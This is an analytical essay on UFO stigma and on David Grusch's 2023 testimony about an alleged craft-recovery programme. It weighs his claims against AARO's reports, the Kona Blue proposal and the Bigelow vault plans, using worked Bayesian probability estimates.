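Believing a false story can do great harm, as it did when American officials used Curveball's false account of laboratories to argue for war. Ridicule does harm that is harder to see, because it stops people from reporting things at all. Vidal and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which serious researchers avoid UFOs for fear of mockery, amateurs with low standards fill the gap, and their poor work justifies more mockery. In a survey they cite, only 37 per cent of 1,460 American professors agreed that universities should research the subject.

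Ridicule can also deter sceptics from speaking publicly. The two experts who recognised the falling objects in UAPx's recordings as a camera fault refused to let the team publish their names because of the taboo on the subject. Their finding is therefore anonymous testimony, which is harder for others to judge.

In *Sovereignty and the UFO* (2008), the political scientists Alexander Wendt and Raymond Duvall offered a deeper explanation of the taboo. They argued that modern states claim authority on the assumption that only human beings rule. A government that seriously asked whether UFOs were alien would, in their view, have to admit that the assumption might be false, so officials deliberately avoid the question and don't know the answer. Wendt and Duvall didn't claim that UFOs are alien or that anybody is hiding the truth.

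Since 2008 the United States has set up AARO, NASA has commissioned a study and the Pentagon has published its files, which counts against the strongest version of Wendt and Duvall's argument. A defender could reply that governments still collect reports without deciding what they are. But officials have simpler reasons to stay away, such as protecting secret sensors, fear of damaging their careers and the poor results of earlier studies. If Wendt and Duvall are right, nobody has looked properly, so the lack of official evidence counts for less, but that is no reason to think that looking would turn up a craft.

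In 2023, NASA's panel on unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP) said that stigma was keeping people from reporting sightings, which left researchers with less data, and that NASA's open involvement could help reduce the stigma. It suggested using the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration and which lets crews report hazards in confidence. Members of the panel had also received threats, and NASA at first declined to name its new director of UAP research.

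Encouraging people to report sightings will bring in more mistakes as well as more data, and AARO already archives most of its cases because they lack enough data. The extra reports are useful only if somebody promptly records the time and direction and saves the original footage. For example, an airline could thank a pilot for her report, save the cockpit video that night, and tell her a week later what it found, such as that she had seen a row of satellites.

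## A worked case: the alleged programme to recover non-human craft

On 26 July 2023 Grusch testified before a House subcommittee alongside two former Navy pilots. One of them, David Fravor, described a white object, shaped like a Tic Tac sweet, that he and three others had watched for about five minutes in 2004. When a member asked all three witnesses whether reporting a UAP had got them into trouble, Grusch replied that he had "never seen anything personally". He was repeating what other people had told him, and said in his opening statement that he was speaking "to the facts as I have been told them" (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*, 2023, official transcript).

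### What he saw, read and heard

Grusch had been an intelligence officer for 14 years. From 2019 to 2021 he belonged to the UAP Task Force, a Pentagon group that preceded AARO. In 2019 its director asked him to identify every special access programme the group needed to know about. Special access programmes have tighter limits on who may know of them than ordinary classified work. He testified that people then told him about a programme that had spent decades recovering crashed craft and trying to copy their technology. He asked for access, and officials refused.

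| Subject | What he told the subcommittee | His basis |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the government has UAP | "Absolutely" | Interviews with more than 40 people over four years |
| Where it keeps them | He knows the exact places | Not given in public, though he told the inspector general, and told the intelligence committees some of them |
| Documents and photographs | Many informants shared "compelling evidence" | He saw it, but didn't describe it |
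| Satellite and other images of UAP | He couldn't explain several cases | He reviewed the images himself as part of his job |
| Bodies | Non-human "biologics" came with some of the craft | The assessment of people who, he said, still worked on the programme. He had seen no bodies |
| Craft | He would say only behind closed doors whether he had seen one | Unknown |

He also left several matters for a closed session: the names of the programmes and companies, any images of crash sites, and whether the government had made contact with the craft's makers. His refusal to say whether he had seen a craft is hard to reconcile with his statement that he had "never seen anything personally", unless he meant only objects in the sky.

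Grusch explained that he was limiting his public testimony to what the Pentagon's security reviewers had approved. One member said that this approval gave the testimony some credibility, although Grusch had just pointed out that the reviewers check only for secrets and that the views were his own. The approval doesn't show that the programme is unreal either. Some people argue that reviewers would never have let him describe a real programme, but reviewers who had never heard of it wouldn't have recognised it.

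His testimony contains four claims, which people tend to accept or reject as a package:

1. Officials told him about a secret programme to recover craft.
2. Officials wrongly kept activities of this kind from Congress.
3. The government holds recovered craft whose makers its own specialists can't identify.
4. The makers weren't human.

There can't be non-human makers unless there are craft, but otherwise each claim could be true without the rest.

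### Did officials tell him?

Grusch almost certainly did not invent his informants, since doing so would have been perjury, and he says he had people with first-hand knowledge speak to the inspector general. Others also came across similar witnesses. AARO had already interviewed about 30 people, and Grusch said he had interviewed a few of them too. In June 2023 a Senate intelligence committee aide texted Sean Kirkpatrick, then AARO's director, about earlier witnesses who had described the programme and given "a few program names". The text is among the messages attached to AARO's *All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office Invitations to Interview Mr. David Grusch* (2024).

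So a reader can give this claim a probability above 95 per cent without believing anything about craft. It is much less clear what the 40 people knew. Grusch didn't say in public how many of them had seen an object, how many had read about one, or how many had heard about one from each other.

### Did officials wrongly keep something from Congress?

Grusch filed his complaint in May 2022, after people told him that the government was operating "with secrecy above congressional oversight". The inspector general's "credible and urgent" finding, which requires only reasonable grounds, therefore bears more on the alleged secrecy than on whether the craft exist.

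Grusch told the subcommittee that the programme's money came from misappropriated funds and from contractors who overcharged the government and spent the surplus on their own research. He raised the subject again on 9 June 2026, at a Capitol event where lawmakers from both parties campaigned for a UAP Disclosure Act, according to KFYI's *Push For UAP Disclosure Comes To U.S. Capitol* (2026). Phillips (2026) reported for Fox News that Grusch accused intelligence agencies of hiding billions of dollars in secret "slush funds". An accusation about money is easier to check than one about craft, because an auditor can trace payments without access to the place where the craft are allegedly kept.

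The best innocent explanation is that somebody told only a very few members of Congress. For the most sensitive programmes, the Pentagon can waive the normal reports to committees, though Grusch himself explained that eight congressional leaders are still supposed to hear about them. Kirkpatrick argued in an email that Grusch couldn't know whether a programme he had "found" was one of these waived programmes. Grusch more or less conceded the point when he testified that some elected leaders had more information and that he wasn't sure what they had shared. A committee member could therefore truthfully say that nobody had told her about a programme, even if the programme was lawful.

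Hidden programmes have real precedents, so the starting probability for this claim needn't be tiny. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that officials failed to report some UAP-related activity as the law required. If the testimony and the inspector general's finding are together three times as likely when this is true as when it is false, the probability rises to 43 per cent. If they are ten times as likely, it rises to 71 per cent. We lack figures on how often such findings prove correct, so suspending judgment seems reasonable.

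### Are there recovered craft?

Taken literally, "objects of unknown origin" is a weak claim, because any large military will have picked up debris that nobody could identify. Grusch meant that the government has craft it has studied for years without being able to attribute them to any country, which is a much stronger claim.

In June 2023 the Pentagon said it had found no "verifiable information to substantiate" claims about crashed alien craft, as ABC7's *'Investigate these claims'* (2023) reported. AARO gave a fuller answer in March 2024, in the first volume of a historical report ordered by Congress. It reviewed government investigations since 1945 and conducted dozens of interviews. According to the Pentagon's statement, reproduced in The Black Vault's *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement*, every hidden programme that interviewees named and described didn't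 exist, was a real secret programme that had nothing to do with alien technology, or led back to a programme that had since closed.

AARO blamed much of the story on circular reporting within a group of people who believed it. It also found cases where one person had misunderstood another. For example, an interviewee claimed that a former serviceman had touched an alien spacecraft. AARO found the man, who denied it and suggested the story might have come from a time when he touched an F-117 stealth fighter.

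AARO also had a sample said to come from an alien craft. Tests showed it was an alloy, mainly of magnesium, zinc and bismuth. Universe Today reported that AARO concluded the alloy was made on Earth, possibly for the Air Force, and had no exceptional properties. This settles the question for that sample but shows little about the alleged programme, because the people running it, if it exists, would be unlikely to have let its best material get out.

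#### Kona Blue and the vault

Several interviewees told AARO about Kona Blue, which they described as a secret Department of Homeland Security programme to recover and study "non-human biologics". AARO's *History and Origin of KONA BLUE* explains that Kona Blue was only a proposal, which Homeland Security's leaders never approved and which never received any money or material. AARO found nothing under that name beyond the slides that proposed it. The interviewees' agreement on the name, department and purpose therefore did not show that the programme had existed.

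The interviewees agreed because there really was a proposal. Its existence explains their agreement whether or not anybody has ever recovered a body.

A file that the Pentagon released in November 2026 shows where some of this may have started. In September 2008 the Defense Intelligence Agency hired a company owned by the businessman Robert Bigelow to study future aerospace threats, in a programme that cost $22 million. The company also wanted physical evidence from UFO sightings. In 2009 it drew up plans for a 5,000-square-foot vault under 15 to 20 feet of earth in North Las Vegas, with concrete walls three feet thick. *Giant underground UFO bunker plan revealed in Pentagon docs* (Matthews, 2026) gives the details.

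The vault was to hold "exotic material or tissue" that the company was still hoping to get from businesses, private individuals and groups, including some in Brazil. Matthews found no sign that the Pentagon approved the vault or that anyone built it.

The plans are weak evidence in either direction. A government that already had craft might not need a contractor to look for hardware in Brazil. But if the secret was well kept, the officials who hired Bigelow might not have known about the craft.

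The file makes false reports easier to explain. By May 2009 the company had 47 full-time staff, some with military or police backgrounds. Any of them could later have said, accurately, that a Pentagon contractor had planned a secret vault for alien tissue. After one or two retellings, that could easily have become a claim that the contractor had such a vault.

Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader who had helped get the money, asked the Pentagon that June to restrict access to parts of the work, citing "several highly sensitive, unconventional aerospace-related findings". In November the agency's deputy director, Letitia Long, replied in a memo that the agency knew of no report sensitive enough to need extra protection. The agency later let the contract lapse, and some of the people involved went on to support Kona Blue. AARO concluded that these supporters had assumed the materials existed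 without offering any evidence.

This could explain some of what Grusch heard, but probably not all of it. He testified that the recoveries began in the 1930s and that some of his informants still worked on the programme. Nobody outside the government knows how many of his 40 informants had any connection to Bigelow or Kona Blue.

#### How good was AARO's search?

UFOpedia's *How good was the AARO Historical Report?* (2026) collects critics' complaints that the report left out whole agencies, misrepresented the historical record, repeated debunked claims and failed to engage with important witnesses and experts. The same page describes AARO's conclusion as defensible as a statement of what AARO found. UFOpedia is an anonymous wiki, so these complaints need checking against the report.

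They also matter to different degrees. Getting the history of old sightings wrong would make AARO look careless, but it has little to do with whether anyone has a non-human craft today. Leaving out an agency could matter a great deal, because finding nothing counts for less if the search missed an agency that could be keeping the craft. At the hearing, Grusch would neither confirm nor deny in public that the Department of Energy was involved with UAP data. The Pentagon's summary says that AARO worked with officials who oversee secret programmes in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, but it doesn't mention Energy.

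The first volume covers information that AARO received up to 31 October 2023, and the Pentagon promised a second to cover everything later. The second still hadn't appeared in November 2026, when Senator Gillibrand was asking AARO for an explanation (Laslo, 2026, *AARO public UFO reporting tool "should go live soon"*). That September, AARO was still looking for records and wanted access to a large private collection, especially material from before 1990 (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon seeks access to vast private UFO records collection*). The delay could mean that AARO has found something awkward, or that it is slow. Government reports are often late, so the delay is hardly evidence of craft.

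#### The interview that never happened

AARO never interviewed Grusch. Its memorandum presents this as his refusal, and the attached messages show a more complicated dispute.

Kirkpatrick began asking through intermediaries in June 2023. One of them, the former defence official Christopher Mellon, passed on Grusch's view that AARO had no legal authority to receive his information and could get it from the inspector general. Kirkpatrick had tried to get the classified transcript of Grusch's testimony, but the intelligence community's inspector general had declined to provide it.

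On 10 November Grusch contacted AARO himself and agreed to an interview four days later. The day before it, he sent a list of legal questions:

- The Pentagon's letter authorising disclosure covered "UAP-related" information without defining it. Many of the activities involved also served ordinary secret programmes, which he would have to expose.
- He wanted a letter from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that released interviewees from their secrecy agreements about intelligence programmes.
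- Part of his earlier testimony was under special CIA handling rules. Had the CIA agreed to let AARO hear it?
- What signed policy allowed AARO to receive secrets belonging to the Department of Energy or the National Security Council?

AARO replied that the law was clear, and "We can discuss when you come in." This didn't help him, because he was asking whether he could lawfully come in and talk. He didn't turn up, leaving a staff member waiting in the lobby for more than half an hour, and later apologised for the confusion and asked again for answers.

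On 8 January 2024 AARO sent him the intelligence director's letter, which allowed people to disclose information they presumed was relevant, as well as UAP-related information, even if a government secrecy agreement covered it. The letter fully met one of his requests and largely met the others, although it named neither the CIA nor the Department of Energy. He thanked AARO and asked for answers to his remaining concerns. In a memorandum of the same date, AARO concluded that he "had no intention" of providing information.

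That conclusion is an inference from two facts. He missed one appointment after raising objections, and he kept asking for written answers. His objections were reasonable in November and weaker after the January letter. There was also personal distrust. One intermediary told AARO that there had been "bad blood" between the two men since 2015.

Grusch and Kirkpatrick even disagree about when they last spoke, which a call log could settle. Grusch testified that he raised his concerns with Kirkpatrick in a classified conversation in April 2022. Kirkpatrick texted Mellon in June 2023 that he and Grusch hadn't spoken for years.

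The missed interview has little direct bearing on whether the craft exist. A sincere witness might refuse to talk to an official he distrusted whether his story was true or false. Grusch hadn't avoided every check either, because he had already spent more than 11 hours with the intelligence committees. But the missed interview does weaken AARO's report as a response to his claims. AARO rejected its own interviewees' claims about the programmes they named, and a few of those interviewees were also Grusch's informants. Outsiders can't tell whether the rest of his list contained anything different.

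#### Putting numbers on it

Suppose that if the government had such craft, there would be a 50 per cent chance that a well-placed officer would have testified to it by now. Suppose also that if it had none, there would be a 5 per cent chance that rumours, misunderstood programmes and proposals like Kona Blue would have led some sincere officer to say the same. The likelihood ratio is then 10. The 5 per cent has to cover any officer, not just Grusch, because the public would be discussing whoever had come forward.

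Forty informants would justify a much higher ratio only if their accounts were largely independent. If each one independently doubled the odds, together they would multiply the odds by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. If all 40 got the story from three people, the figure would be 2³, or 8. The public also hears all of them through Grusch. If there is one chance in 50 that somebody in his position would wrongly think he had confirmed the story, his report can't have a ratio above 50, however good the informants were.

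The lack of evidence the public can check also lowers the odds that the programme exists. If a programme running since the 1930s would have had an even chance of producing such evidence by now, the odds halve.

The testimony and the missing evidence together multiply the odds by 5. A reader who started at 1 in 10,000 goes to about 1 in 2,000:

$$\frac{1}{9{,}999}\times 10\times 0.5=\frac{5}{9{,}999}$$

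A reader who started at 1 in 100 moves to odds of 5 to 99, or about 5 per cent. The two readers heard the same witness and gave him the same weight, so they are still about 100 times apart.

People also disagree about the evidence. A harsh reader might give the testimony a likelihood ratio of 3 and multiply it by 0.2 for the missing evidence. The result, 0.6, counts slightly against the claim. A generous reader might use 50 and 0.9, which gives 45.

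| Prior probability | Harsh reading (0.6) | Middle reading (5) | Generous reading (45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 220 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |

The odds vary by a factor of 100 with the prior and by a factor of 75 with the reading of the evidence, so the two matter about equally. A sceptic who reads the evidence generously ends up close to a sympathiser who reads it harshly. Even the most favourable cell is only 31 per cent, so none of these readers should believe on the public evidence that non-human craft exist. It would be odd, though, to call a claim with that probability absurd.

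### Were the makers non-human?

Grusch said he avoids the word "extraterrestrial" to keep an open mind about where the makers come from. He reported no observation of his own that the makers weren't human. He said people on the programme had judged the bodies to be non-human, and he told the subcommittee that he was a fact witness, not an expert.

Even if the government does have craft its specialists can't identify, they might come from a foreign country or from another part of the American government. Eric Burlison, a Republican congressman from Missouri, asked whether one agency's secret aircraft could crash and another agency recover it and think it was alien. Grusch said he knew of no such case, and that the recoveries went back further than many of the advanced programmes.

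His answer is good if the dates are right, because it is hard to imagine humans building an extremely advanced craft that was recovered in the 1930s. But the dates are themselves hearsay, and we would also expect early dates in a legend that has had time to grow.

Let the sceptical reader say that unidentified craft, if they exist, have a 10 per cent chance of being non-human, and let the sympathetic reader say 50 per cent. On the middle reading of the evidence, the estimates for all four claims are:

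| Claim | Sceptical reader | Sympathetic reader |
|---|---|---|
| Officials told him | Over 95% | Over 95% |
| Officials wrongly kept something from Congress | 43% | 71% |
| The government has craft it can't identify | 1 in 2,000 | 5% |
| The makers weren't human | 1 in 20,000 | 2.4% |

A headline that calls Grusch "credible" could be reporting the top row, the bottom row or anything in between.

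### What would move each reader

The sceptical reader needs evidence that rumour couldn't produce. Public testimony from one of Grusch's first-hand informants would help a little. If it had a likelihood ratio of 5, it would raise the sceptic's probability from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 400. An inventory entry would be much stronger evidence if an independent office could find the entry's reference number in its own register. With a likelihood ratio of 1,000, it would raise the probability from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 3, and a second, independent document of the same quality would make the claim nearly certain.

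A search in the right places should change the sympathetic reader's estimate. Grusch says he gave the exact locations to the inspector general. Suppose members of Congress visited them with full access, had a 90 per cent chance of finding any craft that were there, and found only ordinary work. The sympathetic reader's estimate would then fall from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

The Republican congressman Tim Burchett has already supplied an excuse for such a failure, joking at the hearing that moving vans would pull up at Area 51 as soon as members announced a visit. An unannounced visit would remove that excuse, as long as everyone agreed beforehand that an empty hangar would count as evidence against the claim. A second AARO volume that only repeated the first would change the odds much less, perhaps multiplying them by 0.9 and leaving the sympathetic reader above 4 per cent.

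Cleared investigators could question Grusch's 40 informants one at a time and publish only how many had personally handled or seen a craft, and how many separate sites and decades they described. Those counts could shift both readers' views without revealing any secrets. Grusch told the subcommittee that some people on the programme would testify in a closed session if they had protection, and he offered members a list of cooperative and hostile witnesses. In June 2026 he was still saying that those who know are too frightened to go public, according to TMZ's *UFO Whistleblower David Grusch Says Pentagon Insiders Are Too Afraid to Talk* (2026).

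If none of the 40 witnesses had seen a craft, the likelihood ratio for Grusch's testimony might fall from 10 to 2. The missing evidence would cancel that out, leaving both readers at their priors. If ten had seen craft at different sites in different decades, the ratio might rise to 200. The sceptic would then give the claim a probability of 1 per cent and the sympathiser 50 per cent.
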